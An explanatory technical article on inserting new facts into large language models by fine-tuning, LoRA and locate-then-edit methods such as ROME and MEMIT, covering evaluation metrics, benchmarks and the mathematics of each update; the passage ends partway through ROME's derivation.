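# Fine-tuning, LoRA and locate-then-edit methods for inserting new facts into large language models

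## What it means to insert a fact, and how success is scored

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing a trained language model so that it gives a new answer to a factual question while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It learns facts as a by-product of training on an enormous amount of writing, and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stop changing when training ends, so they gain no new facts. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its weights hold nothing about the months in between.

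Retraining a model from scratch would bring it up to date, but would take far too much computation for the amount of new information. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, turned five months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, into half a million questions and answers. These came to 6.9 million tokens, roughly one two-millionth of Llama 3's training data.

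An easy way to give a model a new fact is to put it in the prompt, either by hand or through retrieval, where a search step finds a relevant passage and places it before the question. The model then has to process the extra text on every query, and somebody has to make sure that the right fact reaches the right prompt. Editing the weights instead adds no computation to a query. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, list this as an attraction of weight editing but think it misleading because of the side effects. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, point out that one well-known method of editing through examples in the prompt needs a strong model to begin with and handles only a single edit.

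### The parts of a transformer

Large language models are, with few exceptions, transformers. For each token of the input, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state, which is 4,096 numbers long in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers (48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the model behind much of the early editing work), and every layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from the tokens that came earlier. The MLP layer, a small feed-forward network, works on one token's state at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as a sum. For one token passing through one layer, it is

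$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + a + m$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the state that enters the layer, $h_{\text{out}}$ is the state that leaves it, attention adds $a$, and the MLP layer adds $m$.

The MLP layer has two weight matrices that matter for editing. The up-projection matrix turns the hidden state into a longer vector, a simple nonlinear function suppresses many of its entries, and the down-projection matrix maps the result back to the original length. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It adds one of these tokens to the text and repeats the computation to get the next one.

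A fact in the prompt changes only hidden states, which disappear when the conversation ends. Editing aims to make the fact permanent by changing a weight matrix. Every later query passes through that matrix, whatever its subject, and this causes most of the problems with editing.

### Three families of method

An edit usually starts from a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. One example is (Grete Stern, married to, Horacio Coppola), from QAEdit, a test set that Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Mirage of Model Editing*.

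Fine-tuning continues the training that produced the model. The procedure measures how improbable the desired answer is under the model, adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable, and repeats. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights, while localised fine-tuning changes only one layer or one matrix. Two localised versions, FT-L and FT-M, are common baselines. FT-L limits how much each weight can change, but it takes its training signal from only the last token of the answer. FT-M trains on the whole answer and leaves the question out of the loss (the quantity that training reduces). Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, attribute FT-L's poor record largely to its reliance on the last token.

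LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also uses gradient training, but keeps the original weights frozen. For a chosen weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape, and the model adds that product to the original. The inner width of the thin matrices, called the rank, determines how many parameters are trained. Some researchers, including Gangadhar and Stratos, use LoRA only to save computation. Others treat it as an editing method in its own right, often using AdaLoRA, a variant that assigns more trainable parameters to the matrices where they seem most useful.

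Locate-then-edit methods compute the weight change more directly. They treat an MLP layer as a table in which the long vector in the middle of the layer is a key that stands for the subject, and the output of the down-projection matrix is the value stored under that key. The method picks a layer that experiments have linked to the recall of facts and finds a value that would make the model produce the new object. It then solves for a change to the down-projection matrix that ties this value to the subject's key while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. ROME, by Meng and colleagues, writes one fact into one layer. Its successor MEMIT spreads many facts over several layers, and the later AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to leave the model's output on existing knowledge unchanged.

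Other editing methods appear mostly as comparisons. MEND trains a second network to predict the weight change, and WISE and GRACE keep their edits in an added memory.

### New facts, replaced facts, and how many at once

Adding a fact that the model lacks differs from overwriting one that it has. If a model has no answer to the question about Stern's husband, the edit has no existing association to replace. An edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris has to override an association that training has reinforced many times, and much else in the model still fits the old answer.

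The literature often does not distinguish between adding a fact the model lacks and correcting one it has wrong. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit as a prompt and a desired answer that differs from the model's current answer. This definition applies whether the model lacks the fact or has firmly learned a wrong one. Thede and colleagues likewise combine newly added and revised Wikidata entries into a single set of changes.

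The number of facts, and the order in which they arrive, matter at least as much:

- In single editing, each fact goes into a fresh copy of the original model. A single-edit score over 10,000 records describes 10,000 models with one new fact apiece.
- In batch editing, many facts go in through one update. Gangadhar and Stratos insert 10,000 this way.
- In sequential editing, each update starts from the model that the previous update left behind. The updates may themselves be batches.

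When facts are inserted in sequence, a researcher can test each one right after its own update or test all of them on the final model. Mazzia and colleagues use separate metrics for the two, since later updates can erase earlier facts. Only tests on the final model indicate what its users would get.

### Five measures, one record

Write $f_0(x)$ for the original model's answer to a prompt $x$, and $f_t(x)$ for its answer after $t$ edits. Let $E$ be the set of edits, each a prompt $x$ with its target answer $y$. $N(E)$ holds reworded prompts with the same targets, and $O(E)$ holds prompts that have nothing to do with the edits. In slightly simplified form, the definitions of Ren and colleagues are:

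$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\mathbf{1}\left[f_t(x)=y\right]$$

$$\text{Generalisation} = \frac{1}{|N(E)|}\sum_{(x,y)\in N(E)}\mathbf{1}\left[f_t(x)=y\right]$$

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{|O(E)|}\sum_{x\in O(E)}\mathbf{1}\left[f_t(x)=f_0(x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise, so each measure is a share of prompts. Many papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

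Portability is measured in the same way as generalisation, but with prompts about a consequence of the new fact. General capability is the edited model's score on ordinary benchmarks. For the Stern record, the five measures are as follows.

| Measure | Prompt to the edited model | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
| Generalisation | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
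| Locality | When was the clock tower built in London? | The same answer as before the edit (the dataset gives 1859) |
| Portability | What is the birth year of Grete Stern's husband? | 1906 |
| General capability | Standard tests such as MMLU and GSM8K | A score close to the original model's |

The locality row hides a disagreement. Under the formula above, a model that dated the tower to 1858 before the edit and still does so afterwards has passed. On the ZsRE benchmark, Meng and colleagues instead compared the answer with the correct one, and there the same model fails both times. Unedited GPT-2 XL gets 24.2% on their version, and after a ROME edit it gets 24.2% again. A low figure of that kind reflects what the model never had, and comparing it with a locality of 95% from another paper makes no sense. (A question so remote from Stern's marriage is also a weak detector of damage, whichever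 way one scores it.)

The portability question is an addition, because Yang and colleagues left portability out of QAEdit, treating it as a matter of reasoning. Such questions are easy to write badly. "In which country was her husband born?" would be a poor test, because Stern herself settled in Argentina and a model could reach the right answer from her biography alone. Even the birth-year question depends on the model already storing Coppola's birth year; if it doesn't, a wrong answer is no evidence against the edit. Thede and colleagues avoid this problem by building two-step questions only from pairs of facts that are both among the updates. For example, one update records that the podcast takes its name from the iPod, another that Apple makes the iPod, and the question leaves out the iPod. Only about 3.9% of the updates could be combined in this way. Portability can also cover aliases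 and reversed relations, such as naming Coppola's wife.

In their fine-tuning paper, Yang and colleagues measure general capability by averaging scores on five tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), Natural Questions (real Google queries), SST2 (classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative), WMT16 (German–English translation) and GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems). The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 averages 57.26 before any edit.

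Any single measure is easy to maximise. Gangadhar and Stratos observe that a model that memorises the edited prompts gets high reliability, and an unedited model gets perfect locality. Many papers therefore report the harmonic mean of reliability, generalisation and locality, which stays low if any one of the three is low. This mean excludes portability and general capability.

### The four main benchmarks

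ZsRE was created in 2017 to test the extraction of relations from text. In the version used for editing, each record contains a question and its answer, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question. Sources disagree on whether the answers are true. Meng and colleagues describe all the records as true facts and print one with the correct commissioning year of a Swiss tank, while both 2025 papers by Yang and colleagues describe the inserted answers as counterfactual. More than one version may be in circulation. Either way, a ZsRE score alone does not show whether the edits corrected the model or introduced errors.

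The 21,919 statements in CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues released with ROME, are deliberately false. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The model is very unlikely to have met such a claim in training, so prior knowledge cannot be mistaken for a successful edit. CounterFact tests locality with prompts about neighbours of the subject, in this case other Turkish institutions that the model should still place in Ankara. This is a stricter test than asking a random question.

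CounterFact is scored more leniently than ZsRE. On ZsRE the target has to be the model's top answer, whereas on CounterFact the new object only has to be more probable than the old one. A model can meet that condition without being edited. Gangadhar and Stratos report 15.2% efficacy for unedited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

According to Yang and colleagues, CounterFact's generalisation prompts put irrelevant text in front of the original prompt instead of rewording it. This is not true of every prompt, since the Gazi record, as Meng and colleagues print it, includes real rewordings ("Gazi University is headquartered in"). But the irrelevant text probably explains a good part of the difference in generalisation between CounterFact and QAEdit. In the single-edit tests of the *Mirage* paper, under the older way of scoring, Yang and colleagues found an average generalisation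 of 0.405 on CounterFact and 0.779 on QAEdit, with reliability at about 0.96 on both. Methods that use noisy prompts when inserting a fact have an advantage on CounterFact. MEMIT and AlphaEdit do this, and Gangadhar and Stratos train on similar prompts, such as a sentence about an actress's mother tongue preceded by "The present invention relates".

Thede and colleagues built WikiBigEdit from real changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. It contains 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight time steps, with rewordings, locality questions and the two-step questions described above. The models they tested could already answer nearly a fifth of the questions. Before using the dataset in their fine-tuning paper, Yang and colleagues removed every question that any of their three models could answer.

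QAEdit has 19,249 records from three ordinary question-answering tests (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA). GPT-4 picked out the subjects and wrote the rewordings, and the locality questions were drawn at random from ZsRE. Each model is edited only on the questions it got wrong, so QAEdit is the benchmark closest to repairing a model's actual mistakes.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

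All the formulas above compare "the model's answer" with a target, and there are two very different ways to obtain that answer. For example, an edit about the first Nobel Prize in physics could have the target "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". For simplicity, we assume each word is one token.

Under teacher forcing, the evaluator feeds the model the correct earlier words of the answer, regardless of what the model would have written. Suppose the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model's first word would be "Albert", which counts as a miss. The evaluator then supplies "Wilhelm", and the model correctly predicts "Conrad". Given "Wilhelm Conrad", it correctly predicts "Röntgen". Scoring stops at the end of the target, and a common metric records the two correct words out of three as 0.67.

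Under free generation, the model has to continue from its own output. After "Albert" it may well write "Einstein", which makes the answer wrong. The text also isn't cut off at the third word. In the *Mirage* paper, Yang and colleagues show an edited model that gives Röntgen's full name correctly and then repeats it over and over, an error that can't appear under teacher forcing. When they switched to free generation with a natural stopping point, a short instruction before the question and a language model as judge, average reliability on QAEdit fell from about 96% to 39%.

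Edited models had trouble stopping partly because earlier implementations left the end-of-text marker out of the target answer, so the edit didn't teach the model to stop. In their later fine-tuning experiments, Yang and colleagues appended the marker to the targets for every method they compared.

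## The mathematics of fine-tuning and LoRA updates

To insert a fact by fine-tuning, one raises the probability of an answer given a question. Let $x$ be the question and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of the answer. The loss is the negative log-probability of the answer:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. An answer with a probability of 1% has a loss of about 4.6, and one with a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same objective for full fine-tuning and for LoRA. The two methods differ in which weight changes they allow.

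### One gradient step on one matrix

A down-projection matrix $W$ turns the long vector $k$ in the middle of an MLP layer into the layer's output $v = Wk$. We assume for now that only one token passes through $W$ and that the answer is the single token "Horacio".

The gradient calculation starts at the model's output, where every token in the vocabulary has a score that the model converts into a probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, or that probability minus one if the token is the right one. If the right token is "Horacio" and it has a probability of 0.02, its derivative is −0.98, and the derivatives of all the wrong tokens add up to +0.98. Backpropagation (the chain rule, applied layer by layer from the output backwards) turns these derivatives into an error vector at the output of our MLP layer, $g = \partial L/\partial v$.

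The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $k_j$ and adds the result to $v_i$, so its derivative is $g_i k_j$. For the whole matrix, this gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,k^\top$$

This is an outer product, in which every row is a multiple of $k$, so it has rank one. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $W$ with $W - \eta\, g k^\top$. For a different prompt, whose vector at this layer is $k'$, the output becomes

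$$(W - \eta\, g k^\top)k' = Wk' - \eta\,(k\cdot k')\,g$$

So the step adds a multiple of the same vector $g$ to the output for every prompt, in proportion to the overlap between $k'$ and $k$. Only prompts with zero overlap are unaffected. A question about another photographer's marriage probably has a vector similar to the one for Grete Stern, so the step probably makes "Horacio" more likely there too.

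Real questions have several tokens, and attention in later layers carries information from all of them to the point where the answer begins. The gradient is then a sum of outer products, $\sum_i g_i k_i^\top$, with one term per token. Each training step adds more terms, but if $W$ is the only matrix being trained, the vectors $k_i$ come from frozen weights and are the same at every step. Under plain gradient descent, training on a question and answer of twelve tokens therefore changes $W$ by a matrix of rank at most twelve, however many steps it takes. This limit no longer holds if lower layers are also trained, or with Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight separately.

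The loss has no term for other questions, or for other wordings of the same question. Both omissions affect results in experiments. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with a version of MEMIT on LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Fine-tuning with a constraint on side effects scored 0.99 on CounterFact's original prompts, but generalized to other wordings much less well than MEMIT did.

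Zhu, Rawat and colleagues gave the classic demonstration of the effect on other facts in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020). They used BERT-Base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters that fills in blanks in sentences. It correctly answered 28.85% of the questions in their test set. They then changed 32 facts by training only the first of its twelve layers, with no other restriction. The model gave the new answer for 75% of the changed facts, but its accuracy on the unchanged facts fell to 0.3%.

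### Four ways to protect other knowledge

Ideally, training would minimise the loss on the new facts on condition that the loss on all other facts stays about the same. Checking that condition at every step is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a limit on how far the weights may move:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\le\tau$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights. After each step, the procedure moves the weights back to the nearest point within the limit. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, this means shrinking the whole change. If it is on the largest change to any single weight (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), it means clipping each weight's change at $\pm\tau$. Zhu and colleagues got more stable results from clipping. For the same BERT layer and 32 facts, they report:

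| Limit on each weight's change | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% |
| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% |
| None | 75.00% | 0.30% |

The limit helps a great deal, but no setting in the table gives both a high success rate and an undamaged model. One reason is that small weight changes add up. With a limit of $\tau$, a single entry of the layer's output can still move by as much as $\tau\sum_j|k'_j|$. If $k'$ has 14,336 entries of average size 0.1, a limit of 0.001 allows a shift of about 1.4. The limit is also the same for every weight, whether or not other facts depend on it. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for this with an approximation of the Fisher information (roughly, how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight), but found it no better than clipping.

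A KL penalty constrains the model's predictions instead of its weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they agree. Given a set $R$ of unrelated texts, a typical form of the loss is

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{z\in R}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid z)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights can then move a long way if the predictions on $R$ don't change, but knowledge that $R$ doesn't touch has no direct protection. In early experiments for *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a KL penalty worked better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalises movement in the weights that seem most important to earlier learning. They also imposed a cap when comparing methods. An edited model's loss on general text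 could exceed the original's by at most 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, depending on the test. A more recent method, *EtCon* (2025), brings the old model into the training objective in another way, through the ratio of each target token's new probability to its old one. It trains only the feed-forward weights.

Mixing other facts into the training data adds gradient terms that oppose the unwanted changes. Gangadhar and Stratos mix in random unedited facts or ones similar to the edit. Judging by the equation for $k'$, similar facts should be especially useful because their vectors overlap most with the edited one. Zhu and colleagues had limited success with mixing. In preliminary experiments, mixing without a limit on the weights did not stop the forgetting. When they used a limit and started from a BERT model already trained on the original facts, mixing raised accuracy on the other facts from 43.40%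 to 46.47% but lowered accuracy on the 32 changed ones from 77.84% to 74.31%. They point to an imbalance in the training, where a run with 512 changed facts covered those facts ten times but only about a tenth of the examples for the rest.

Training a single matrix or layer changes fewer weights. In their fine-tuning paper, Yang and colleagues found that training just the up- or down-projection matrix preserved general capability better than training larger parts of a layer. But limiting training this way isn't enough to prevent forgetting, since the BERT model that forgot nearly everything had changed in only one layer.

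### FT-L and FT-M

FT-L combines two of these protections, the limit on each weight's change and the restriction to one layer. Papers often credit it to Zhu and colleagues, who published no code. *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024) notes that later researchers have used a re-implementation by Meng and colleagues. That version uses a different loss from ordinary fine-tuning, and published descriptions of the loss disagree.

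According to Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, FT-L uses a single prediction to raise the probability of all the answer's tokens at once:

$$L_{\text{FT-L}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(\text{next token}=y_t\mid x)$$

Yang and colleagues write instead that the loss covers only the last token of the answer, which would make it $-\log P_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$. Zhang and colleagues introduced FT-M as a correction. It trains the same layer on the ordinary loss given at the start of this section.

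The table shows which words each loss makes more probable at each point in the earlier answer, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", where each word is one token.

| Text so far | FT-L, all words at once | FT-L, last word only | FT-M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Wilhelm, Conrad, Röntgen | – | Wilhelm |
| Question + Wilhelm | – | – | Conrad |
| Question + Wilhelm Conrad | – | Röntgen | Röntgen |

The all-at-once version takes the probabilities of all three words from the same distribution. They can't add up to more than one, so the loss is lowest, at $3\ln 3\approx 3.3$, when each word has probability one third. A model that reached this minimum would be equally likely to begin its answer with "Wilhelm", "Conrad" or "Röntgen", and no term in the loss would have trained it to say "Conrad" after "Wilhelm".

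The last-word version has a different problem. The original model may well already complete "Wilhelm Conrad" with "Röntgen", in which case the loss and its gradient are close to zero and training changes almost nothing. If the model began its answer with "Albert" before training, it will probably still do so afterwards.

With a one-token answer, both versions of FT-L reduce to the ordinary loss, as they did for every answer in the benchmark behind the BERT results above. The fault matters only for longer answers, but its effect there is large. Zhang and colleagues edited a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and measured success rates of 45% to 66% for FT-L on four factual datasets, compared with 99.98% to 100% for FT-M. Even the FT-L figures overstate how much the edits achieved. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, also scored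 the unedited model on three of the datasets, and FT-L improved on it by only 5 to 16 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues tested many edits in one model and scored free generation. FT-L never exceeded 0.6% reliability, even after they corrected the order of training over many facts. The same correction brought FT-M to at least 99.7%. An older result that fine-tuning can't insert facts may therefore apply only to FT-L's loss. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) likewise lists the choice between one token and the whole answer among four factors that affect fine-tuning results.

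Training with FT-M's loss keeps raising the probability of every token in the answer, including ones the model already predicts well. *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (2025) finds that this overfits some tokens more than others, and links this uneven overfitting to poor portability.

### LoRA

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

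For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, $A$ is $r\times d_{\text{in}}$ and $B$ is $d_{\text{out}}\times r$. $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. The rank is $r$, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

The down-projection matrix of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so it has 58,720,256 weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains $16\times(14{,}336+4{,}096)=294{,}912$ parameters, about 0.5% as many. The product $BA$ still has 58.7 million entries, usually all nonzero. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured a storage capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter.

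Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is then zero, so the adapted model begins identical to the original. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and training would never change them.

The factor $1/r$ makes it easier to compare ranks. As Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains, $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one products, all with the same expected change at the first step. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, whose expected change doesn't depend on the rank. In the paper's experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. It was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate puts one of them at a disadvantage.

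LoRA can adapt any weight matrix. In 2021, Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLP layers for future work, and many researchers copied this choice. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on attention alone performed worse than adapters on MLP layers alone with about the same number of parameters, and that adding attention adapters to the MLP ones brought no gain. A weak LoRA result in an editing paper may therefore partly reflect which matrices the researchers adapted.

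After training, one can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$ and store the sum, so the model runs exactly as fast as before. Subtracting the same product restores the original $W$, apart from rounding. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB, plus one shared copy of the base model. An adapter can also stay separate, though this requires some extra computation. A server can then hold many adapters and apply a different one to each query, which would let it switch off an edit where it isn't wanted, whereas a merged edit applies to every query.

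Editing benchmarks often use a variant instead of plain LoRA. AdaLoRA writes each weight update as $P\Lambda Q$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal. During training, it sets the diagonal entries that seem least important to zero, so some updates end up with a higher rank than others. RoseLoRA forces many entries of the low-rank product to zero, row by row and column by column, so that only selected weights change.

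When Yang and colleagues tested both methods with the corrected training order, AdaLoRA's reliability was between 88.5% and 97%, while RoseLoRA's never rose above 4.1%. They attribute RoseLoRA's low reliability to its excessive limits on what can be trained. RoseLoRA did leave Llama 3's average capability score at about 57, where it started, but it had little opportunity to lower the score because it inserted almost nothing.

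### Why low rank does not confine an edit

Hu and colleagues chose a low-rank form because they expected the weight changes needed for a new task to be simple. Their results on GPT-3 supported this. With adapters on two of the attention matrices, the model's accuracy at turning questions into database queries was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. They did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and gave the example of one in a language absent from the original training. These experiments tested whether a low-rank change is enough to learn a task, not whether it leaves other knowledge unchanged.

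Rank 16 hardly restricts an update for a single fact. Plain gradient descent on one matrix with a twelve-token question and answer produces a change of rank at most twelve, which a rank-16 adapter could represent exactly. Even a rank-one change $ba^\top$ can affect every prompt, because it adds $(a\cdot k')\,b$ to the matrix's output for an input $k'$. If $a$ points in a direction that most inputs share, the change adds nearly the same vector for nearly all prompts.

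LoRA can even create overlap between unrelated prompts. At the first step only $B$ changes, because the gradient for $A$ is multiplied by $B$, which starts at zero. Under plain gradient descent, the effect on another prompt is then proportional to $(Ak)\cdot(Ak')$ instead of $k\cdot k'$. If $k$ and $k'$ are orthogonal, a random projection from 14,336 dimensions to 16 typically gives them a cosine similarity of about 0.25, positive or negative. An ordinary gradient step on $W$ would leave the second prompt's output at this layer unchanged, while the LoRA step shifts it by roughly a quarter as much as the edited prompt's. Later steps also change $A$ and could reduce this overlap, but the loss doesn't penalize it.

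Hewitt and colleagues suggest that editing may benefit from less expressive kinds of fine-tuning, and in their tests on Pythia models, LoRA did better than both full fine-tuning and MEMIT. But all the methods they tested had to stay under a cap on general-text loss, so the protection didn't come from low rank alone. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, which had no such cap, AdaLoRA and FT-M both inserted nearly every fact, but AdaLoRA disturbed the model more, with lower locality on all four factual datasets (75.76% against 89.78% on ZsRE, for example). This difference may not be due to rank, since FT-M trains one layer and AdaLoRA spreads its changes over many matrices.

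*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. The paper broke the trained matrices down into their singular values and directions, which show how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each direction.

An update's effect on other facts depends on which inputs it acts on. ROME's update also has rank one, but ROME uses least squares to choose a direction that changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

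## The mathematics of ROME and MEMIT updates

ROME first uses an experiment called causal tracing to choose the layer to edit, then uses gradient descent to find the value to store there, and finally solves a least-squares problem to store it.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much a single hidden state contributes to the recall of a fact. Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL with 1,000 statements that the model already completed correctly. A prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" goes through the model three times:

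1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model largely loses the subject and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

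If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on. The state's indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Two groups of states could restore much of the lost probability. One was at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from there. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points.

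Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP layers and of attention separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

These last two figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, since restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect. This fits awkwardly with ROME, which writes a fact into one layer. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could hold the whole fact. The traces are consistent with this but don't establish it. The averages also hide exceptions. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the important token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", but ROME always takes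 its key from the subject's last token.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines the separate question of whether tracing finds the best layer to edit.

### The key and the value

The key is the long vector in the middle of the chosen MLP layer, at the subject's last token. It varies with whatever text comes before the subject, so ROME averages it over random openings:

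$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, such as "Grete Stern", and the $x_j$ are short prefixes that the model generates. Without these prefixes, ROME's combined score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Using longer prefixes, or more than the standard twenty, made almost no difference.

In a GPT model, the state at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. In "Grete Stern was married to", the relation comes after "Stern" and so doesn't affect the state there. The key therefore represents only the subject, "Grete Stern was born in" produces the same key, and the relation affects the update only through the value.

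To find the value, ROME treats the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token as a free vector $z$ and looks for the $z$ that makes the model give the new answer:

$$v_* = \arg\min_z\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}(o^*\mid x_j + p) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{m:=z}(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big)$$

The notation $m:=z$ means that the model runs with $z$ in place of the layer's real output. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for the new object $o^*$ after the prompt $p$, "Grete Stern was married to". The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises any change in how the model continues the prompt $p'$, "Grete Stern is a". It is meant to ensure that the model still describes Stern as a photographer after the edit changes whom it names as her husband.

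ROME searches for this minimum with up to 20 steps of the Adam optimiser, because no formula gives it. Each step needs backpropagation through the layers above the edit. The search stops early if the loss falls to 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the new object if the KL term is negligible. ROME therefore contains a small training run, although papers often describe it as a closed-form method. The run adjusts only the 1,600 numbers in $z$, whereas fine-tuning the matrix that ROME edits would adjust about 10 million weights. The whole edit took about two seconds on one GPU.

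### Solving for the weight change

ROME now needs a new matrix $\hat W$ with $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Many matrices satisfy this, and ROME chooses the one that best preserves the layer's other associations. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that ordinary text produces, and the columns of $V$ the matching outputs. The problem is

$$\min_{\hat W}\;\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

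Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit, so that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Write $C = KK^\top$ for the second-moment matrix of the keys. With a Lagrange multiplier $b$ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat W C = VK^\top + b\,k_*^\top$. Subtracting the first equation leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = b\,k_*^\top$, and therefore

$$\hat W = W + b\,a^\top, \qquad a = C^{-1}k_*, \qquad b = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{a\cdot k_*}$$

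The value of $b$ follows from the constraint. The result doesn't depend on the trained transformer layer being a least-squares optimum, which it probably isn't. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) defines the outputs to preserve as the layer's current outputs, $V = WK$. The first equation then holds automatically, and the solution is the same.

Listing all the keys from a model's training is impossible, but the formula requires only $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated once per model from 100,000 keys. They took these keys from every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. The overall scale of $C$ cancels out of ROME's update, so computing $C$ as a sum or as an average gives the same edit.

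The update has the form $ba^\top$, the rank-one change from the discussion of LoRA. For any other key $k'$, the output becomes

$$\hat W k' = Wk' + \rho(k')\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \rho(k') = \frac{k'^\top C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

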